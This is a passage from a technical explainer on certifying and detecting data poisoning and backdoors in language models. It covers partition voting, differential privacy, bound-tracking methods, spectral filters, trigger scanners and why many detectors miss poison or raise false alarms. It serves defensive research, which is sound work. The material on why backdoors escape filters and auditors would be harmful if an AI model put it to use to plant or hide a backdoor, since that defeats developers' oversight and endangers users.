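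A certified answer is stable but may still be wrong, for instance if every honest page contains the same mistake.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by letting each training example affect only one of many models:

1. Apply a hash function to each training example. This turns the example into a number, which determines which of k parts it goes into.
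2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give the input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.
4. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's. Half of this margin, rounded down, is the number of examples that an attacker can add or remove without changing the answer.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer instead sorted the documents alphabetically and cut the list into equal parts, one new document near the top could shift others into different parts. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

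Suppose 1,000 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on an answer, and A beats B by 700 votes to 300. Adding one document changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from A to B and reduces the margin by two. After 200 such changes, the vote is tied and a fixed rule decides the winner. The certificate therefore covers 200 changes if the rule favours A and 199 if it favours B. Replacing a document counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

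Unlike the guarantees of robust statistics, the proof assumes nothing about what clean data look like. It also assumes nothing about how poisoning works, since it treats any model trained on even one poisoned example as fully under the attacker's control.

The certificate also covers triggers, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. Suppose a prompt contains the trigger "seven green kettles", and the phrase wouldn't affect any of 1,000 models trained on clean data. Then 499 poisoned documents can't change the vote to the attacker's answer, even if the developer doesn't know the trigger.

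However, the developer only sees the votes after any attack. If 300 poisoned documents have changed 300 of the 1,000 votes, the leek still wins, but the visible margin is 400, which certifies the answer against only 200 changes, so the developer can't tell from the votes that it is safe from 300 documents. Withstanding m added documents requires about 2m parts, but proving this from the votes after an attack has changed m of them requires about 4m.

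### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed training images at which half of the test images were still both correctly labelled and certified.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
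| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the data into more parts raises the highest possible certificate, k/2, but leaves each model with less data. Digits are easy enough that a model trained on about 20 of them is right half the time, and the vote corrects most of the errors. On the harder images, the models become too inaccurate for their votes to agree.

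The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate, and half of the test images were certified against 392 wrong labels. Language model pretraining has no separate labels, but the same idea would let every model train on sources that the attacker can't reach.

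Later work improved the certificate obtained from the votes. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split the data into kd smaller parts and train kd models on d parts each. Every model still gets 1/k of the data, but each example now reaches d models. The improved certificate also takes into account that an attacker gains nothing from a model that already votes for the answer they want. With k = 50 and d = 32, the share of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly and certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. This required training 1,600 models instead of 50.

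Bagging trains each model on a random selection of the data. Its certificates hold only with high probability, because the developer must estimate the vote from a limited number of selections. According to Wang, Levine and Feizi, bagging methods certified fewer than 40% of CIFAR-10 images against ten poisoned ones, with a 0.1% chance of error. They also note that the risk of a false certificate accumulates as a service answers more questions. A much better method may not exist. The lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues implies that splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as little data as possible.

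### The cost for pretraining

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters by adding 250 documents to 260 billion tokens of text. To certify an answer against 250 added documents without relying on a tie-breaking rule, a developer needs to split the data into at least 501 parts, even if the models trained on those parts all agree. Each part has about 519 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters, a five-hundredth of the original size.

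The obstacle is lost quality, not computing power. The 501 small models have about 13 billion parameters in total, so running them all takes about as much computation as running the original. Training them takes only about a five-hundredth of the original's computation, because each parameter is trained on much less text. Giving every part the full 260 billion tokens would require about 130 trillion tokens and 501 times the original computation.

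With a larger corpus, each part can support a larger model. Splitting the 33 trillion tokens used to train the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* into 501 parts would give each part about 66 billion tokens, enough for a model with 3.3 billion parameters. That is a usable size, but far smaller than the 1.6-trillion-parameter model that the company trained on the whole corpus.

These figures assume a unanimous vote. If 80% of the models choose one answer and 20% another, certifying the majority answer against 250 added documents takes about 835 parts, which shrinks each model to 16 million parameters. If the attacker can replace documents, each replacement counts as two changes, so even a unanimous vote needs 1,001 parts.

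Splitting the corpus among models works worst for rare facts. Only 40 honest pages mention the Little Marrow show, so at most 40 of the 501 models learn who won, and the others guess. Even if their guesses are so scattered that the leek wins with 40 votes, the certificate can't cover more than 20 documents. A single model trained on the whole corpus would have all 40 pages in its training data.

Usual corpus preparation also breaks the rule that one document may affect only one part. During deduplication, a poisoned page can displace a near-identical clean page from another part, which counts as two changes. If the developer uses the whole corpus to train a quality filter or choose mixture weights, one page could in principle influence every part. For a certificate to be valid, the developer would have to fix these steps in advance or carry them out separately for each part.

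However, the certificate probably greatly underestimates how many poisoned documents a real attack would need. It assumes that one is enough to control a model, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor at any model size. If the 501 small models were equally resistant, an attacker who knew the hash function would need more than 25,000 documents to control 251 of them. But nobody has proved such a threshold, and the smallest model in those experiments had 600 million parameters.

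### Counting websites instead of documents

The hash can be any fixed function of the example, so a developer could hash the website's domain name instead of the text. All pages from one domain would then go into the same part, and the certificate would count domains rather than documents. An attacker with one domain could change at most one vote, however many pages it had. The same limit would apply to an attacker who bought an expired domain and replaced its pages, because the domain name stays the same.

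Certifying a unanimous answer against ten bad domains requires splitting the training data into 21 parts. With 260 billion tokens, each part has about 12.4 billion, enough to train a model with about 620 million parameters. If the attacker controls few domains, this is much better than training 501 tiny models.

Counting poisoned domains works poorly against an attacker who leaves comments on hundreds of honest sites, because each of those sites counts as a poisoned domain. An attacker can also buy new domains cheaply. Splitting the data by domain would produce parts of uneven size, since a few sources supply a large share of the text. A developer could give the most trusted of these sources to every model and split only the rest, but the certificate would then depend on those sources being trustworthy.

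### From one token to a whole answer

An image classifier outputs one label, while a language model generates hundreds of tokens in a row, and each token affects the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the voting method to handle such sequences in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*.

A certificate can guarantee that an output is stable, meaning the attacker can't change it at all, or that it is valid, meaning the attacker can't turn it into one of a set of harmful outputs. Validity is often the guarantee that matters, because an answer can begin with "To" instead of "You" without doing any harm.

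Validity can also be much easier to certify than stability. Suppose that, of 100 models, 50 vote for "leek", 45 for "carrot" and 5 for "turnip" as the next token. Three changed votes are enough to put "carrot" ahead, so the token is stable against only two changes. To make "turnip" win, the attacker has to take votes from both of the others. After 28 changes, "turnip" has 33 votes but one of the others still has at least 34, so the attacker needs 29 changes.

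For a longer answer, all the models can vote on one token, add the winner to the text and then vote on the next. The certificate for the whole answer is the lowest one among its tokens, so a single close vote makes it low. Having each model generate a whole phrase before the vote is faster, but the models may produce slightly different wordings and split the vote.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this on fine-tuning. They split 50,000 examples of requests and matching software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The copies' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, but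 running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Free text is harder to certify. For chatbots trained on people's preferences between answers, the team used 20 parts. With a simple vote, OLMo-1B's answers were stable for an average of 6.1 tokens against one changed example and 0.5 tokens against nine. Certificates against a particular unsafe answer held for longer, about 21 tokens against one changed example and 9 tokens against nine changed examples.

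The vote worked much better in practice than these certificates guarantee. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the highest attack success rate was 48.9% for a single model and 5.7% for the vote. This supports the suspicion that one poisoned example is rarely enough to compromise a model.

These certificates offer no protection against poisoned pretraining data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so they would all inherit any backdoor in it and might vote unanimously for the attacker's answer. Ghitu and Wicker limit their claims to changes in the fine-tuning data and list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The voting theorem does apply to a prompt with a trigger if the trigger came from fine-tuning data. But certifying ordinary test prompts doesn't show what would happen with an unknown trigger, so a developer would have to calculate a certificate for each answer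 as users ask for it.

Ghitu and Wicker also describe related guarantees for narrower tasks. Pei and colleagues (2023) used splitting and voting to protect text classifiers against trigger words. For chatbots that look up documents before answering, Xiang and colleagues (2024) used a method that consults each document separately and combines the results, so that a few corrupted documents can't determine the answer. It covers the documents that the chatbot looks up, but not those it was trained on.

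### Differential privacy as a defence

Splitting the data limits each document's influence to one model, while differential privacy limits a document's influence on a single model trained on all the data. Differential privacy was designed to stop anyone from learning much about one person's record from a published result, but the same limit restricts what a poisoned record can do.

Let S and S′ be two training sets that differ in one document, and M a training procedure that involves randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set E of possible trained models,

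P(M(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) ∈ E) + δ.

Here ε and δ are privacy parameters, and smaller values mean less influence. If δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure. E can be any set of models, such as all those that praise turnips whenever a prompt contains "seven green kettles". The guarantee therefore covers triggered inputs, even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. But it bounds only the probability that training produces a model in E, and doesn't certify any particular answer or show that the answer is correct.

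Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that private learners resist an attacker who controls a few examples, but that the protection weakens as the number grows. Under pure differential privacy, changing one document multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so changing m documents multiplies it by at most e^(mε). Keeping this bound below 2 for 250 documents requires ε to be below (ln 2)/250, or about 0.0028.

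A factor of 2 is stricter than necessary if the backdoor would almost never appear by chance. If clean training produces it one time in a million and the developer accepts a 1% risk, the factor can be 10,000, which allows an ε of up to about 0.037. However, the developer would have to assume the one-in-a-million rate, since confirming it would take millions of training runs.

The δ term also grows with each change. For m documents, the amount added to the probability is

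δ(e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.0028 and m = 250, this is only about 360δ. With a large ε, it grows exponentially, and the guarantee becomes useless even for an outcome that would never happen without poison.

### The largest privately trained language model

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters under differential privacy. It was the largest such model with downloadable weights at the time. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software used to train it, still gives it as the example of private pretraining. Google has also used the software to fine-tune models with several billion parameters, but private fine-tuning doesn't limit the influence of documents in the pretraining data.

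At each step, the training program limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. Large batches help average out the noise. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch for 100,000 steps, or about 53 trillion tokens in all. This is roughly four passes over its 13-trillion-token dataset, and over 2,600 times the amount given by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

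The guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence. With 250 poisoned sequences, the bound multiplies the probability of a backdoor under clean training by e^500, or about 10²¹⁷, so the guarantee sets no useful limit. If clean training would produce the backdoor one time in a million, six poisoned sequences could raise the bound to 16%, and seven would push it above 100%. At 13 sequences, the δ term alone exceeds 1, however rare the backdoor would be under clean training.

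The protection is even weaker when measured in documents. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, so one of that length takes up at least two sequences. VaultGemma's training could also repeat a document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee. One document could therefore account for 14 sequences, which is already too many for the guarantee to give useful protection.

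The table compares VaultGemma with two other models. Gemma 3 is the same size, has a newer design and was trained without privacy, while GPT-2 is much older. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | School science (ARC-Easy) | Completing a text (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
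| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now performs comparably to ordinary training from about five years earlier. The gap is widest for trivia, as one would expect if a model can't learn much from any single document. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap in the factual accuracy of generated text. On science topics, the average score was 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. The ε needed for 250 documents is about 700 times smaller than VaultGemma's, and reaching it would require far more noise or far larger batches.

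The actual protection could be better than the bound. The team gave VaultGemma the beginnings of about a million training passages and found none that it could continue from memory, whereas all the earlier Gemma models had memorised some. But this test concerns separate passages, and 250 poisoned documents all teach the same pattern. A private learner is meant to learn patterns that many examples share, and the definition of privacy cannot exclude a pattern that an attacker wrote.

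### Bounding every possible training run

Splitting and privacy both change how the developer trains the model. A third approach stays closer to normal training and calculates how much poisoning could have changed the model's parameters. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a range for each parameter instead of a single value, and these ranges contain every model that an allowed attack could produce.

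At the start, each range contains only the parameter's initial value. At each step, the method

1. calculates the lowest and highest gradient that each clean example could have, given the current ranges
2. allows for the worst effect of replacing up to n examples in the batch
3. updates both ends of each range.

If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the training program has to cap every entry of each example's gradient, because otherwise one example could move a parameter by any amount. After training, a prediction is certified stable if every model with parameters within the ranges gives the same answer, and certified correct if that answer is also right. The proof assumes that the initial parameters, the order of the data and the training settings are fixed.

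The ranges tend to become too wide. The simple version calculates a separate worst case for each parameter, although no single attack could achieve all these worst cases. It also allows n poisoned examples in every batch. In the hypothetical corpus of a billion documents, 250 poisoned ones would affect at most 250 of the 500,000 batches, but this method would allow for 250 in each batch of 2,000, or an eighth of the data. Larger networks and longer training make the ranges even wider.

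The experiments used small networks, often with most of their parameters frozen. In one, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier to recognise a type of eye disease, using batches of 6,000 images. The certified accuracy stayed above that of the original classifier until the attacker could mislabel about 600 images per batch. For handwritten digits, the method took seconds, while Levine and Feizi's 3,000 models took about 20 hours. However, their vote gave stronger certificates at every budget tested.

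Abstract Gradient Training can cover a trigger if the developer specifies every change that the attacker might make to an input. For the eye images, the attacker could change each pixel slightly. Even without poisoned data, changes of 0.009 on the pixel-value scale brought the certified accuracy on altered images below 50%. In text, the attacker could add almost any phrase, so the developer would have to specify a vast set of changes.

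More precise calculations are possible but slow. On a model with 10 parameters and 128 training examples, the simple method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. Mixed-integer programming, which solves problems that combine continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices, reduced the total width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into one such problem. Solving it exactly gives the most damaging attack and a certificate that no attack within the budget can do more damage. They tested the method on linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. With 100 examples and a one-hour limit, the method found provably optimal attacks only for budgets of up to five wrong labels. For larger budgets,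 the unfinished calculation still gave a valid but inexact bound on the damage. They also explain how to include triggers by letting the attacker change the test inputs, but they didn't test this.

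## Can poisoned documents or a poisoned model be detected?

A language model certified against a few hundred poisoned documents loses much of its quality, so developers might prefer to find the poison and remove it. They can search the documents before training or examine the finished model for a backdoor. Manoj and Blum's equivalence between filtering and robust learning suggests that neither approach is easy, and every guarantee so far depends on an assumption about the attack or the data.

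### Spectral signatures

The spectral filter looks for bad points that pull the data in the same direction. It fails on raw images because they vary too much. However, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) found that the filter can work on the features a neural network learns from the images. The trigger predicts the attacker's label so well that training makes it prominent in these features.

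Their method first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, it takes the feature vectors of all examples with that label and finds the direction in which they vary most. It discards the examples furthest from the mean along that direction, then trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose that a share η of the examples with one label are poisoned, and that neither the clean nor the poisoned features have a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the distance Δ between their means satisfies

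Δ² ≥ 6σ²/η.

As with the spectral filter, the variance that the poisoned group adds, here about ηΔ², has to stand out against the ordinary variance.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. Adding 250 poisoned images to one label made the network misclassify about 90% of images with the trigger. After filtering, the error on these images was within 1% of a clean network's. The method discards 1.5 times as many images as the developer assumes are poisoned. In this test it discarded 375, so it lost at least 125 clean images, or 2.5% of the label's original 5,000.

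The condition requires a gap of about 11 standard deviations when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 2,450 when 1,000 documents in a billion are. For a fixed number of poisoned documents, the guarantee therefore gets weaker as the corpus grows, and a backdoor may need no more documents in a larger corpus.

Applying the method to smaller groups of documents would help. If a developer could find 20,000 documents that included all 1,000 poisoned ones, the required gap would again be 11 standard deviations. Labels provide such groups for images, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) also applies the method one label at a time. Pretraining text has no labels, and sorting it another way might not put the poisoned documents together.

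Later tests on images were less encouraging. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reimplemented the method and tried it on eight attacks, with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned. In the four attacks that used wrong labels, networks trained on the filtered data classified 13% to 78% of triggered images correctly. In the other four, they classified 72% to 86% correctly, compared with the usual accuracy of about 87% on clean images.

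### Effective poison with little curvature

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves that some effective poisoning leaves almost no trace in another spectral test, which measures the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends as the input changes. The proof concerns kernel ridge regression, which Granziol uses as a model of very wide neural networks. This method bases each prediction on the training examples most similar to the input, as measured by a function called the kernel.

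The attacker adds m nearly identical examples with the same wrong label. For a common nonlinear kernel, their effect on the output for a triggered input is proportional to

m/(Nλ + m),

where λ is the strength of the penalty on complex solutions. As in the model with one weight, whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters depends on how λ changes with N.

The curvature equals R times the square of the effect, where R depends on the kernel. For a linear kernel, R is roughly constant, so a strong effect always comes with noticeable curvature. For a nonlinear kernel, R can be close to zero, so a strong effect can come with very little curvature. This happens when similarity is near its maximum, where it barely changes.

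This doesn't prove that the method of Tran and colleagues fails, because their method measures the variance of learned features instead of curvature. But Granziol's experiments give some reason to doubt it. In a classifier's last features, clean images from nine classes were on average 5.1 to 6.2 units from the centre of the attacker's target class. Adding the trigger reduced that distance to 1.1 to 1.8 units, so poisoned and clean examples with the same label may differ little in these features.

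Granziol's remedy is to penalize the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input during training, with strength κ. This makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the input, including the trigger. But Granziol proves that a larger κ always makes the model fit its training data less well. The table shows the drop in performance for an image classifier with 2% of its data poisoned.

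| κ | Accuracy, 90 passes over the data | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor after 90 passes, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Longer training recovered 3.9 of those points but also brought back most of the backdoor. The paper describes some of its networks as immune to poisoning, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. It includes no tests on language models, where a worse fit could mean losing rare facts.

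### A trigger is also a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that detecting backdoors is impossible in general without assumptions, because a trigger can be the same as a natural feature of the data. They planted a backdoor by adding hats to correctly labeled pictures of cats, so that the classifier tended to label images containing a hat as cats. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on unpoisoned data label it "tennis ball".

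The same can happen with text. Suppose the regulars on a gardening forum have a running joke: when one of them writes "seven green kettles", the others reply by praising turnips. Their 250 posts could match word for word what the prankster would have written. A detector given only the text has to treat both cases alike, so it either misses the attack or removes the joke. Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples and don't state their claim as a theorem, but the reasoning resembles the proof about kohlrabi, where two different truths produced the same data.

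Every defence therefore relies on an assumption. Tran and colleagues assume that poisoned and clean examples are far apart in the learned features. Other defences assume that triggers are small, or that poisoned examples don't improve the model's performance on clean ones. Levine and Feizi's certificates hold for any data, but they are useful only if a model can do well without learning patterns that appear in just a few examples.

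Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature, such as its confidence in their labels, when k of the training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the difference that one more example makes. The assumption is that, when the training set includes a certain fraction of the poisoned examples, the trigger is stronger by some margin than any other feature found in equally many examples.

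This lets them prove that the poisoned examples are the only solution to a certain optimisation problem, provided they can also accurately estimate how each training example affects the output for every other one. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so they used an approximate search and removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores, or 20% in one case. New networks trained on the remaining examples classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly in all eight attacks, and their accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

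They estimated the effects by training 100,000 small networks per attack, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10. For a billion documents, the table of effects alone would have 10¹⁸ entries. The assumption can also fail when there is a lot of poison. In one attack with 5% of the data poisoned, half of the poisoned examples were enough to produce the full effect, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. They had to use smaller subsets to make the trigger visible.

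The assumption also looks doubtful for web text. The opening words of a common software licence almost completely determine the next several hundred words, so a search for the strongest feature might well find licences first.

### Can a backdoor be provably undetectable?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier, but can get any application approved by using a secret key to change it very slightly.

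Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only someone with the key can produce but a program can check. Someone who can only send inputs to the original and backdoored classifiers can't find, in any realistic amount of time, an input on which they differ. The second construction's backdoor stays hidden even from a bank that sees all the weights and training data, but it applies only to certain simple models with random features. In this construction, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

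Neither result transfers to poisoned web text, because someone who contributes pages doesn't control the model's code or its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, given the success of spectral methods.

A more recent theorem, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), supports this distinction. It concerns the rule that decides whether an input contains a trigger. If an attacker can teach a model this rule with m labelled examples, a defender with m such examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. If no efficient program can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it through training either. The attacker therefore can't use the labels of poisoned data to create a backdoor that only they can activate.

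The theorem is about reconstructing the rule from examples of triggers, and it doesn't show how to get those examples. It also excludes attackers who tailor the training inputs to a secret rule. Kaneko tested whether existing trigger-search software could supply the examples, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, the search worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings that all had to be present, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten the defence usually failed. The software was also given the exact response the attacker wanted, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

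### Checking one input at a time

Instead of judging a whole model, a defender can try to recognise a trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
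3. The attacker chooses another function from the class that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the best defender fails with probability of order dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a billion, the probability is about one in a million. The defence adapts the vote of Hanneke and colleagues, using the suspect function to label the small random samples from which each voter learns. If the function disagrees with the vote on an input, the defender rejects that input.

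The attacker in this game can rewrite the function directly, so the defence would also work against poisoning that met the other conditions. But the trigger is chosen at random, while an attacker on the web picks their own. Christiano and colleagues explain that defence is impossible if the attacker chooses the trigger, because adding a backdoor then looks the same as removing one. The bound is also uninformative for a language model, because dε is far above 1 if d is anywhere near the number of parameters and ε is one in a million.

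They also studied defenders with limited computing time. If a class is efficiently learnable, it is efficiently defendable, but the reverse isn't true. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, checking an input takes no longer than running the tree once. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, which is broad enough to include neural networks. Kaneko points out that this negative result requires an attacker who chooses the function directly, so it doesn't apply to one who can only supply training data.

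### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove backdoors without detecting them to washing one's hands without first checking for germs.

For example, suppose f is a function on whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and the correct answers satisfy f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u) for every u. A backdoor has corrupted the answers to 1% of the inputs, including x. Instead of asking for f(x), the user picks u at random and asks for f(x + u) and f(u). Each of these two inputs is a random number, so the chance that either answer is corrupt is at most 2%. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating this with other random values of u and taking the most common result.

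The paper proves similar results when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. It assumes nothing about how the backdoor got into the model, and the attacker may choose the input. The guarantees therefore cover data poisoning, as long as the model is accurate on average and the true labels have the required structure.

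To use the method on a chatbot, a developer would need to work out the answer to one question from the answers to several random ones, and language has no known structure that makes this possible.

### What a million false alarms cost

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports one of the best recent results, for pairs of images and captions. Across 19 poisoned datasets, its filter caught an average of 98.4% of poisoned pairs and flagged 5.4% of clean ones (the false-positive rate), while three other filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9% of poisoned pairs.

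Results for text are much worse. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that a perplexity filter caught no more than 2.8% of poisoned fine-tuning examples at a false-positive rate of 5% or less. Ordinary curation isn't meant to find poison. Zhang and colleagues tested four public pipelines on three published attacks and the output of tools such as Poison Fountain, and concluded that the pipelines select documents by format and don't check whether the content is correct. Some poisoning leaves no example of the target behaviour in the data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens.

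Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean a million false alarms in a corpus of a billion documents. At one minute each, a reviewer would need about 16,700 hours to check them, or eight years of full-time work. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents and the detector caught them all, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.000025% for even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

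Discarding the million documents takes less work than reading them, but it removes about 1.5 billion tokens, probably including a lot of unpoisoned text on rare subjects. At TraceGuard's rate of 5.4%, the developer would discard 54 million documents.

A filter may not have to catch every poisoned document. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not, so removing 60% of the poison could have been enough. Partial removal helps only against attackers with a limited supply of documents. If two filters each had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and made independent mistakes, they would both flag only about 1,000 clean documents in a billion, but a strange page that one filter wrongly flags may well be flagged by the other too.

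### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

If a developer has already seen a model misbehave, data attribution can help find the cause. These methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output and rank the examples by that estimate. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests several of these methods on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including their ability to find known backdoor examples. It measures how many of the top-ranked examples are poisoned, which is useful for investigating a short list of suspect examples but doesn't give a false-positive rate for a whole corpus.

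A high rank also doesn't prove that an example caused the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimated influence of examples corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting them. The search also has to start from a bad output, which the developer may never see if the trigger is hidden.

### Auditing the finished model

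Someone who downloads a model usually can't search its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes an auditor who has the model's weights and knows what kind of harm to look for, but has neither the data nor a clean version of the model for comparison.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for this situation. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner tries to make the model repeat them. It then looks for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's outputs and in its attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

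Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner also depends on the poison appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts without a prompt from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor, and only one was related to it. Pretraining could make detection harder. If a model's unprompted output mirrored its training data, and 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, only about one text in four million would resemble a poisoned document.

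Scanners that search for a trigger phrase can't find one if the subject of a request sets off the poisoned behaviour instead. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly available trigger scanner on 18 models whose poisoned behaviour appeared whenever they did a certain task. The poisoned models' median score was 0.143, slightly below the 0.169 of eight clean models. A model with an ordinary trigger phrase scored 0.86.

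False-positive rates can also depend on how the developer trained the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The method had produced no false alarms until the researchers tested it on six clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, and it flagged two of them. Rescaling the changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that test. But it examines only what fine-tuning changed, so it isn't designed to find a backdoor already present after pretraining.

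Other detectors check each prompt as it arrives, the situation Christiano and colleagues studied. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests one for models that write by filling in hidden words instead of going from left to right. On clean models, it wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of prompts. At those rates, a service that receives a million prompts a day would get at least 52,000 false alarms.

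Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity have done better in controlled experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a score above 99% for recognising when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. This score is the chance that a random bad case ranks above a random harmless one. A detector with a high score can still raise many false alarms. For example, a detector that ranked 1% of harmless prompts above every triggered one would score 99%, but catching even one triggered prompt would mean flagging 10,000 of every million harmless prompts.
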